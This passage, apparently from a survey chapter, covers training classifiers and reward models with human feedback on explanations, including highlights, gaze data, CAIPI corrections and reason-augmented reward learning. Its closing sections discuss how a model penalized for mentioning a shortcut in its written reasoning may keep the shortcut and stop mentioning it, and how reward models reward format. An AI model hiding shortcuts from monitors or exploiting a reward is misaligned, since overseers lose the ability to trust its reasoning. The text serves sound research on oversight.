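When the researchers then shortened the explanations to the two numbers that determined the label, accuracy was only about 75%, even though the explanations now identified the right feature directly. A model can reach 75% without knowing which pair matters, because the two pairs give the same answer half the time and guessing is right in half of the remaining cases. Hase and Bansal warn against assuming that a model interprets an explanation as a person would. The model processed the two numbers as more of the sequence and had no instruction to count them. If the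 two pairs always agreed in the training data, the model did not learn which pair mattered even when it was given the full list of four numbers.

Highlights used in a loss don't have quite this problem, because the developer decides what a mark means and trains the classifier accordingly. A gradient penalty can make the classifier rely on one of two features that always agree rather than the other, as it did with "excellent" and "subtitled". But the developer can choose the wrong meaning, for example by treating every unmarked word as irrelevant.

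On three real data sets with written explanations, looking up explanations produced no significant gain. One of them, TACRED, asks how two people or things mentioned in a sentence are related. With 5,000 training examples, explanations added 0.3 points, whereas doubling the number of examples added 1.3. Hase and Bansal think the real data failed at least one of the conditions they had identified in the counting task:

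- The explanation makes it easier to infer relevant information than the input alone does.
- It also helps with other examples.
- The input contains something that lets the program find the right explanation.
- The model can work out how to interpret it.
- The classifier and the look-up program are each reasonably good before the other starts learning from it.

### Human gaze and written reasoning

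Current models that handle images and text can write out their reasoning, so human feedback can also guide its steps. For *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (2026), Sarch, Campbell and colleagues recorded where people looked as they read charts, counted objects or searched for something in a picture, over 7,109 trials. They used a large model to turn most of these recordings into written reasoning in which each step names a location in the image. They fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on this reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct answers and did not use gaze.

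The table gives average accuracy (%) on six benchmarks. Agreement measures how well the locations the model identifies predict where people looked. A uniform guess would score 0, and the agreement between two halves of the human data was 1.97.

| Reasoning used for fine-tuning | Fine-tuned: accuracy | Fine-tuned: agreement | After reinforcement learning: accuracy | After reinforcement learning: agreement |
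|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written without gaze | 64.2 | 0.71 | 68.8 | 0.99 |
| One step for every point people looked at | 55.9 | 1.04 | 65.3 | 1.03 |
| The same, with gaze shuffled between examples | 55.8 | 0.01 | – | – |
| Steps at selected gaze points only | 62.8 | 0.82 | 67.3 | 0.99 |
| Gaze as an optional guide | 65.3 | 0.84 | 68.8 | 1.15 |

Imitating every human glance worked no better than imitating glances from the wrong example, and barely improved on the original model's 55.5% accuracy. People look back at things partly because their memory is limited, and models that learned to do the same often became confused and got stuck in loops. Gaze helped most when the large model could skip some gaze points and add others, but it raised accuracy by only 1.1 percentage points, and the gain disappeared after reinforcement learning.

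The gaze-guided model still named locations more accurately after reinforcement learning, with 84% of them on or near the thing it was describing, compared with 80% for the model trained without gaze. This makes its reasoning easier for a person to check, but a model's answer may not depend on the locations it writes down.

Written reasoning without gaze also helps on only some tasks. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model on written reasoning ("rationales") generated by GPT-3.5. Compared with training on answers alone, this lowered accuracy on 11 of 18 tasks but raised it by more than 40 points on each of four sets of maths problems. Harder tasks tended to gain more. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) reports better results on tasks not included in the training, mainly for smaller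 models.

### Marks or more labels

Annotators could spend the time they use for highlighting on labelling more examples. Highlighting roughly doubled the time per review for most annotators in the 2007 study, so labelling and highlighting 300 reviews takes about as long as only labelling 600. Katakkar and colleagues trained support vector machines with contrast examples on different numbers of reviews, which allows a comparison at similar annotation times. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

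| Training reviews | Film reviews | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| 300 with highlights | 77.6 | 72.0 |
| 600 with labels only | 78.5 | 57.3 |
| 1,200 with labels only | 75.2 | 55.7 |

For the same annotation effort, highlights and plain labels did equally well in domain, but highlights did almost 15 points better on Yelp, where even 1,200 plain labels could not match them. However, these classifiers were poor. Zaidan and colleagues' ordinary support vector machine did much better on film reviews with 800 labels, so a better baseline might have narrowed the gap. Joshi and colleagues also conclude that time spent marking features improves out-of-domain accuracy more than time spent labeling.

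For natural language inference, however, ELECTRA scored higher on MultiNLI after training on 1,500 pairs without marks (82.8) than after training on all 6,318 pairs with marks (81.9).

Marking only some of the data lowers the cost. With tagging, ELECTRA did about as well on Yelp when a quarter of the reviews had highlights (84.5%) as when all of them did (84.6%). Tao and Shokri tried marking only the rarer class in a set of 90 cat and 10 fox drawings. They tested whether the network could tell the two head shapes apart without the rest of the drawing. Accuracy was 57% with labels only, 64% with marks on the ten foxes and 66% with marks on all 100 drawings. At the study's prices, the ten marks cost 36 cents and the full set $3.60. With 1,000 drawings in the same proportions, marks no longer helped.

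Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2024) report in *Training Better Deep Learning Models Using Human Saliency* that training with image regions marked by people gave higher accuracy with much less data when detecting synthetic faces, fake irises and abnormal chest X-rays. They also explored automatic annotation as a cheaper source of marks.

### Where marks are worth collecting

The evidence for collecting feedback on features is strongest when the model will have to work on data unlike its training data. Sentiment classifiers and a BERT argument detector gained more accuracy on such data than on data from the training domain, so a developer who tests only on familiar data could easily miss the benefit.

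Feedback is also more likely to improve accuracy if the same evidence means the same thing in many examples. This is plausible for sentiment words, and the counting task shows how much a reusable explanation can help. The results for inference are less clear, because some methods did improve accuracy there.

Marks are less useful when the model can already find the evidence. The advantage of VisFIS shrank with a larger, pretrained model, and reinforcement learning erased the accuracy gain from gaze data. As models improve, marks are therefore likely to help mainly on tasks where labels are scarce or the training data contain a shortcut that a person can recognise.

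Finally, the marks should cover nearly all of the evidence, and training should let the model vary how it uses them. Carton and colleagues' best model could still read unselected words, and the best gaze-trained model could depart from the human path. Bao and colleagues likewise gained more accuracy from translated highlights than from the originals.

A developer who is unsure whether these conditions hold can mark a few hundred examples and run the random-highlight control on data from a new source before paying for more marks.

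## Correcting AI systems through their explanations

In explanatory interactive learning, people can correct a model's explanations during training instead of marking relevant features beforehand. The model makes a prediction and shows which evidence it used, and a person rejects any evidence that should not count. The next round of training includes the correction, and the cycle repeats. This focuses people's effort on the faults of one particular model, but it relies on the same explanation to reveal a fault and to repair it.

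### The loop in CAIPI

Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, built the loop into a program called CAIPI. It adds explanations to active learning and computes them with LIME. (The name comes from caipirinhas, which contain limes.) Each round has five steps:

1. Train a classifier on the examples labelled so far.
2. Choose an unlabelled example, typically one the classifier is unsure about.
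3. Predict its label and list the few words or image regions that contributed most.
4. Show a person the example, the prediction and the explanation.
5. Turn the person's response into new training examples.

If the prediction and the explanation are both right, the person does nothing. If the prediction is wrong, the person gives the correct label and can ignore the explanation. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, the person marks the parts that should not have counted. For each marked part, CAIPI adds copies of the example with the same label but that part changed. Teso and Kersting call these copies counterexamples. They differ from contrast examples, which remove good evidence and should score lower.

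In the two-review example, the smallest-weights classifier labels the positive review correctly, but an explanation would show "excellent" and "subtitled" as equally important. If a person rejects "subtitled", CAIPI can add a positive review that contains only "excellent". "Excellent" then needs a weight of at least 1, and the penalty on squared weights reduces the weight of "subtitled" to 0. The same correction to the negative review produces the sentiment rule.

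CAIPI can replace the part with a random value, a chosen alternative, or the value from another example of the same class. The choice matters because the last option would change nothing if every positive review were subtitled.

Teso and Kersting tested the corrections on pictures of clothing with the same kind of corner patch that Ross and colleagues had added to digits. Accuracy was 48% without corrections, 82% with one counterexample per training image and 85% with three, about the same as with the gradient penalty. A simulated user corrected every training image perfectly, so the experiment tested only the effect of the corrections, not the whole loop.

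Another test used Ross and colleagues' tiny colour images, in which two rules fit the labels equally well. Counterexamples hardly affected a support vector machine with the usual penalty on squared weights. But they steered a machine with a penalty on absolute weights, which favours rules with few features, towards whichever rule the simulated user wanted. Corrections therefore work only if the classifier can represent the rule the person has in mind.

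### Diseased leaves and the gel around them

In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020), Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues applied the idea to a real scientific problem. They photographed discs cut from sugar beet leaves, some healthy and some infected with a fungus that causes leaf spots. Only about half of the infected samples had visible spots. Each disc lay on agar, a nutrient gel. They took both ordinary colour images and hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths, including some that people can't see.

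A network trained on the hyperspectral images reached a balanced accuracy of 99%, where guessing gives 50%. The team found this suspicious for such a hard task. They computed a Grad-CAM heatmap for each test image and grouped similar heatmaps. The heatmaps highlighted the leaf in healthy samples but the agar in infected ones, even when the leaf had visible spots. The agar reflected light differently around infected leaves, so it was a useful clue in this laboratory, but there would be no agar in a field.

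A plant biologist judged that the background of an image was never a valid reason for a classification. The team used this rule to make a mask for every image, then retrained the network with a gradient penalty on its last convolutional layer. After retraining, the highlighted areas in the heatmaps shifted to the leaf, and often to the spots on it.

These new heatmaps are weak evidence of a repair, because the penalty acted on the same kind of explanation. The team had no test images without the shortcut, so they replaced the background in the existing images with a uniform value. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent.

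| Hyperspectral test images | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 99 | 95 |
| Background set to the average of the background | 81 | 87 |
| Background set to the average of the whole image | 50 | 82 |

With one of the two replacements, the original network did no better than guessing, while the corrected network still classified most samples correctly. The correction therefore changed what the network relied on. The corrected network's accuracy still fell from 95% to between 82% and 87%, so it may still have relied partly on the agar, but the drop could also have occurred because the altered images were unlike anything in training.

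The correction was less successful on the ordinary colour images. Accuracy fell only from 89% to 87%, but no setting of the penalty made the network ignore the background completely. Schramowski and colleagues explain that the corrected hyperspectral network mainly used wavelengths outside the visible range, so ordinary images may not contain enough valid evidence for a network to stop relying on the background.

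### What the loop needs

The loop works only if four conditions hold:

- The explanation is faithful enough to show the bad evidence.
- The person can recognise that the evidence is bad.
- The correction changes what the model relies on.
- The explanation stays informative after people have used it for training.

Schramowski and colleagues state that their method assumes the first two, faithful explanations and faithful feedback. The leaf experiment met the third for one kind of image but only partly for the other.

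### Shortcuts nobody suspects

The biologist was already suspicious, and the agar was visible in every image. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens without those advantages. They added a shortcut (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to one class of images, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. To check whether a network relied on the shortcut, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. This switched the prediction to the shortcut's class more than 85% of the time in the networks they counted as relying on it, and less than 10% of the time in normal networks.

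Attributions could reveal a tag or stripes when the researchers knew what to look for and the image contained it, but they were less effective for blur. They also sometimes pointed to a shortcut that a normal network did not rely on, so a person giving feedback could waste effort correcting a fault that doesn't exist.

Adebayo and colleagues imitated someone who doesn't know the shortcut by comparing the two kinds of network's explanations for ordinary images. None of the methods they tested reliably distinguished the networks. This is unsurprising when the shortcut is a tag, because an attribution can't highlight a tag in an X-ray that has none.

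They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some participants were warned that the classifier might rely on a shortcut. No kind of explanation was effective for finding a shortcut among those who weren't warned. Even with the warning, only one method helped, and only when the shortcut was visible. That method measures how strongly the output depends on a concept the user has named, so it can't find a shortcut that nobody has thought of.

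The result applies to the methods they tested. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to compare explanation methods on this problem and concludes that some may detect unknown shortcuts. Schramowski and colleagues grouped heatmaps across a whole test set, which is a more systematic search than looking at single images.

CAIPI's way of choosing examples could make the problem worse. It shows people examples the classifier is uncertain about, but a shortcut often makes a classifier confident, so people may seldom see the predictions that depend on the shortcut. A simple precaution would be to include some confident predictions, chosen at random.

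### How well people correct explanations

Correcting a model through its explanations requires people to reject the bad ones, and earlier research raised the concern that the order in which they see the model's mistakes may affect whether they do. In one study, people who first saw a system work well relied on it too much, while people who saw early errors underestimated it. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) tested this order effect with 713 people in a task closer to real correction.

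Participants saw blurred photographs, each with a box that supposedly showed where a classifier had found a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. In the first experiment, 60% of the boxes each participant saw were correct, but most of the errors came early for some participants and late for others. The score was the share of the true face area that the participant's final box covered.

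The order hardly mattered, and average scores were 0.75 or 0.76 in every group. The clearest effect was on wrong boxes in difficult images, where people who had seen most of the errors early kept slightly less of the model's box (an overlap of 0.19, compared with 0.24 for the others). In the second experiment, participants believed that the model had been updated between two sessions. Its accuracy before the supposed update had almost no effect on their corrections afterwards.

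The quality of the explanation mattered more than the order. In the first experiment, scores averaged 0.80 when the box was correct and 0.69 when it was wrong. Part of this gap comes from the task itself, because confirming a correct box gives a perfect score, while moving a box by hand rarely does. There was little sign that wrong boxes misled people badly. People's final boxes overlapped the original wrong positions by 0.18 on average, compared with 0.125 if everyone had moved them exactly onto the faces.

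This is encouraging, but nearly everyone knows what a face looks like, whereas deciding whether a patch of an X-ray is relevant takes expertise. Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge that even scientists don't always know the right reasons. The classifier was also fictitious, so the experiment could not show whether corrections of this quality would improve a real one.

People's trust is a separate difficulty. Teso and Kersting showed 17 students a simulated program learning a rule about small black-and-white images. The three sessions used the same images and predictions and differed only in the explanations.

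| Explanations | Students who believed the program had learned the right rule |
|---|---|
| None | 35% |
| Settled on the right pixels | 65% |
| Never settled on the right pixels | 12% |

Schramowski and colleagues repeated the study with 106 people and again found that wrong explanations reduced trust even when the predictions were correct. Teso and Kersting take their result as evidence that explanations guide trust appropriately, but explanations can do so only if they are faithful. The explanations in the study came from a script, and the students had no way to tell whether a real program was using the highlighted pixels. People could place the same trust in a model trained until its explanations look right, even if those explanations are unfaithful.

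### Explanations that people have already corrected

Correcting a classifier's explanations can improve the explanations more than the classifier's behaviour, as Dembinsky and colleagues found with planted shortcuts. CAIPI reduces this risk by adding counterexamples to the training data and leaving LIME out of the loss. The counterexamples train the classifier to give the right answer when the rejected part of the input changes, and LIME then explains the retrained classifier.

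If a developer repeats the loop until the explanations satisfy the person, the loop selects for models whose explanations look right. Such a model may have dropped the shortcut, or it may still use the shortcut without LIME detecting it. Replacing the background, as in the leaf experiment, can distinguish these cases because it doesn't rely on the explanation.

### Reasons for preferring one output

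Explanations can also help to correct reward models, which score an AI system's outputs during training. Developers usually train a reward model on comparisons in which a person picks the better of two outputs. If the model gives them scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that the person prefers A is

exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the recorded choices likely. Like a label, a choice doesn't include the reason for it. If people tend to prefer answers that are both kinder and better formatted, the reward model can learn to score answers by their formatting. The consequences are worse than in an ordinary classifier, because the AI system then trains to raise that score and may exploit the shortcut.

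*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) uses a stated reason to narrow the possibilities. Its method, ReCouPLe, scores recordings of a robot's movements. In one set of tasks, the robot should handle the larger of two cubes, but within each task the larger cube is always the same colour during training. Each comparison comes with the reason "the cube is larger".

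A language model that stays fixed turns the reason into a list of numbers ψ and the task description into another list θ. A trainable network turns the recording into a third list φ, and the reward is φ·θ. ReCouPLe splits φ into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder at right angles to it:

φ_reason = (φ·ψ / ψ·ψ) × ψ

φ_rest = φ − φ_reason

Multiplying each part by θ gives the reward the reason explains and the reward it doesn't. Suppose φ has two numbers, one for size and one for colour, with ψ = (1, 0) and θ = (1, 1).

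| Cube the robot handles | φ | Reward from the reason | Reward from the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large red | (1, 3) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Small blue | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Large blue | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Small red | (0, 3) | 0 | 3 | 3 |

This reward model ranks the training pair, large red and small blue, correctly, but when the colours swap, it prefers the small red cube. ReCouPLe discourages this with two losses. One applies the preference formula to the reward from the reason alone. The other is the squared difference between the two remainders, which is (3 − 0)² = 9 for the training pair and would fall to zero if colour stopped contributing. A third term keeps the reason from accounting for the entire reward. For data in which many reasons apply, Hwang and colleagues offer a looser version that only requires the reason to account for more of the preference than the rest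 does.

In this small example, the first number in φ means size by assumption. In the real method, the network learns φ, and if the larger cube were red in every task, the network could encode colour in the direction of ψ and satisfy both losses. The experiments make this harder because the larger cube is red in some tasks and blue in others, so the same stated reason accompanies conflicting colour shortcuts.

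The table shows the average accuracy, in per cent, of the stricter version of ReCouPLe on pairs with swapped colours. The robot's input was either direct measurements of the scene or camera images.

| Training | Measurements, 2 tasks | Measurements, 4 tasks | Images, 2 tasks | Images, 4 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices, each task separately | 68.5 | 80.6 | 38.9 | 32.3 |
| Choices, tasks together | 71.0 | 86.4 | 42.0 | 70.5 |
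| Choices and an extra score for the reason | 71.0 | 85.0 | 55.2 | 88.9 |
| ReCouPLe | 88.0 | 87.8 | 84.7 | 98.5 |

With two tasks and direct measurements, ReCouPLe reached 82% accuracy on picking up a cube, compared with 54% for training on choices from that task alone. With four tasks, training on comparisons without reasons worked almost as well as ReCouPLe on measurements but much worse on images, where colour is easier to learn. Most of the benefit came from the loss that restricts the remainder. Without it, average accuracy for two tasks on measurements fell from 87% to 73%, close to the result without reasons.

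Accuracy on picking was still 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons. But a program generated all the reasons, and they were always correct. Real people's reasons would be vaguer and sometimes wrong.

In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) collected people's reasons as tags on 350 comparisons of robot routes. Their network predicts the tags through a separate output. This approach has the same weakness as joint tagging of highlights. Adding the learned reward to the task's own reward raised the success rate from 67.5% to 77.5%, but that comparison measures the combined effect of the preferences and tags.

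### Right verdicts for unsound reasons

Some newer reward models are language models that write a judgement before they choose between two responses. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user has frozen during a presentation. One response is sympathetic and the other is cold and clinical. The reward model correctly picks the sympathetic one, but its stated reason is that the response uses a bulleted list.

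Lai and colleagues measured how often this happens. They compared the reasoning behind each judgement with a reference explanation, then calculated the percentage of correct judgements whose reasoning did not match the reference. The figures below are for HelpSteer3, a collection of human comparisons.

| Reward model | Correct verdicts (%) | Unsound reasons among correct verdicts (%) |
|---|---|---|
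| RRM-32B | 74.7 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts | 75.5 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 76.3 | 29.2 |

Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B look equally good when judged only by their verdicts. When Lai and colleagues used each to train a smaller language model, the smaller model kept improving with Qwen3-14B, but its performance collapsed with RRM-32B even though the reward kept rising. Training Qwen3-14B on verdicts alone made its verdicts slightly better and its reasons worse. Rewarding it only when both the verdict and the reasons were right improved both. The language model trained with this last version of Qwen3-14B averaged 61.7 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 59.4 for the one trained with the verdict-only version.

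Across the reward models tested, verdict accuracy on HelpSteer3 correlated at 0.37 with the later performance of the language models, while a score that also required sound reasons correlated at 0.95. This large difference comes from only a handful of reward models, several of them versions of the same one. Gemini 3 Pro wrote or compiled the reference explanations, judged whether others matched them, and had the lowest rate of unsound reasons itself, at 5.6%, so the measure may partly reflect how much a model reasons like Gemini.

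Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, stayed closer to what people had written. They split human explanations into separate points and measured the share that also appeared in a model's own list of reasons. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini had similar verdict accuracy, but o3-mini's score for reasons was almost 50% lower. Both models chose correctly in one comparison of advertisements with a 100-character limit. o3's reasons matched three of the four human points, including the fact that one response broke the limit. o3-mini's reasons matched none, and the model praised the other response for its label "Under 100 Characters" without checking its length.

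Training on verdicts alone again made the reasons worse. The share of human points that the model recovered fell from 0.25 to 0.21, and one-sided praise rose from 18% of its reasons to 62%. Wang and colleagues then multiplied the reward for the verdict by a reward for matching the human points. The share of human points recovered rose to 0.37, and one-sided praise almost disappeared. On creative writing, where the annotators were different, the gain was much smaller, from 0.24 to 0.25.

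Both groups measured plausibility, which is agreement with a reference. A reward model could learn to name the right evidence and still base its verdict on format. Wang and colleagues saw a similar problem when they rewarded the reasons alone. The model gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. Some evidence suggests that the combined reward also changed behaviour. It raised accuracy from 83.6% to 86.7% on RM-Bench, which tests for style bias among other things, and a language model trained with the improved reward model scored 69% on creative writing instead of 62%. A more direct test would change only the format of the two responses and check whether the verdict changes.

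### Written reasoning

Many AI systems now write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or monitoring programs can check it for signs of bad evidence or improper methods. If developers then train a model by penalizing reasoning that mentions a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty either by no longer taking the shortcut or by taking it without mentioning it.

Someone who judges the model only by its stated reasoning cannot tell whether it has stopped taking the shortcut or only stopped mentioning it. A model that still takes the shortcut without mentioning it resembles a network that satisfies a gradient penalty by making its output flat around the training examples, because both still use the shortcut but no longer show signs of it.

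The parallel is limited because written reasoning and attributions are produced differently. A fixed formula computes an attribution from the network, and a developer can check it by applying another formula to the same network. Written reasoning is an output, so training can change it as directly as it changes an answer, and no formula can recover what the model would have written without the penalty.

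Unlike an attribution, a language model's written reasoning can also affect its answer. The model's earlier words become part of its input as it continues, and for a long calculation it may need the steps it has written down. Such steps are probably more informative than a comment the model could omit without changing the result. But penalizing the text may then damage useful reasoning as well as hide bad reasoning. Written reasoning can also describe a plan or a weakness in the grading, while a highlight can only mark parts of the input.

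### Training on explanations or keeping them as a check

Training on explanations is useful because it can correct faults that labels can't. Every label in the leaf data was correct, and more images from the same laboratory would have contained the same agar. One judgement from a biologist raised accuracy on images with a changed background from chance to 82%. In the reward-model studies, training on verdicts alone made the stated reasons worse, so leaving explanations out of training doesn't keep them sound.

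Rewarding a model for giving checkable evidence together with the right verdict seems safer than penalising bad evidence wherever it appears in the text. A model can avoid the penalty by not mentioning a shortcut, but to earn the reward it has to produce evidence, such as the specific flaw in a response. The reward still makes the stated reasons less useful for monitoring, because a model trained to give good reasons may give them whether or not it used them.

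The reason to keep some explanations out of training is that people need a way to notice faults nobody has corrected yet. Participants in a study by Adebayo and colleagues could not find shortcuts they didn't already suspect, even though nobody had trained on the explanations they saw. Training a model to produce acceptable explanations is unlikely to make such shortcuts easier to find, and it could remove the few signs of them that exist. An AI system's written reasoning is especially worth keeping out of training, because it may mention a shortcut that the developers never thought to test for.

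A developer can use explanations both to correct a model and to check it. Counterexamples and altered backgrounds add a person's correction to the training data without rewarding the model for explanations that look right. The developer can use one explanation method to guide corrections, keep another out of the loss as a check, and test whether the model's predictions change when the features people rejected are altered. The second method loses its value as a check if the developer keeps retraining until it shows no faults, because this selects for models that pass the check. When the check does reveal a fault, finding and changing the examples or rewards that caused it is safer than training the model against the check.
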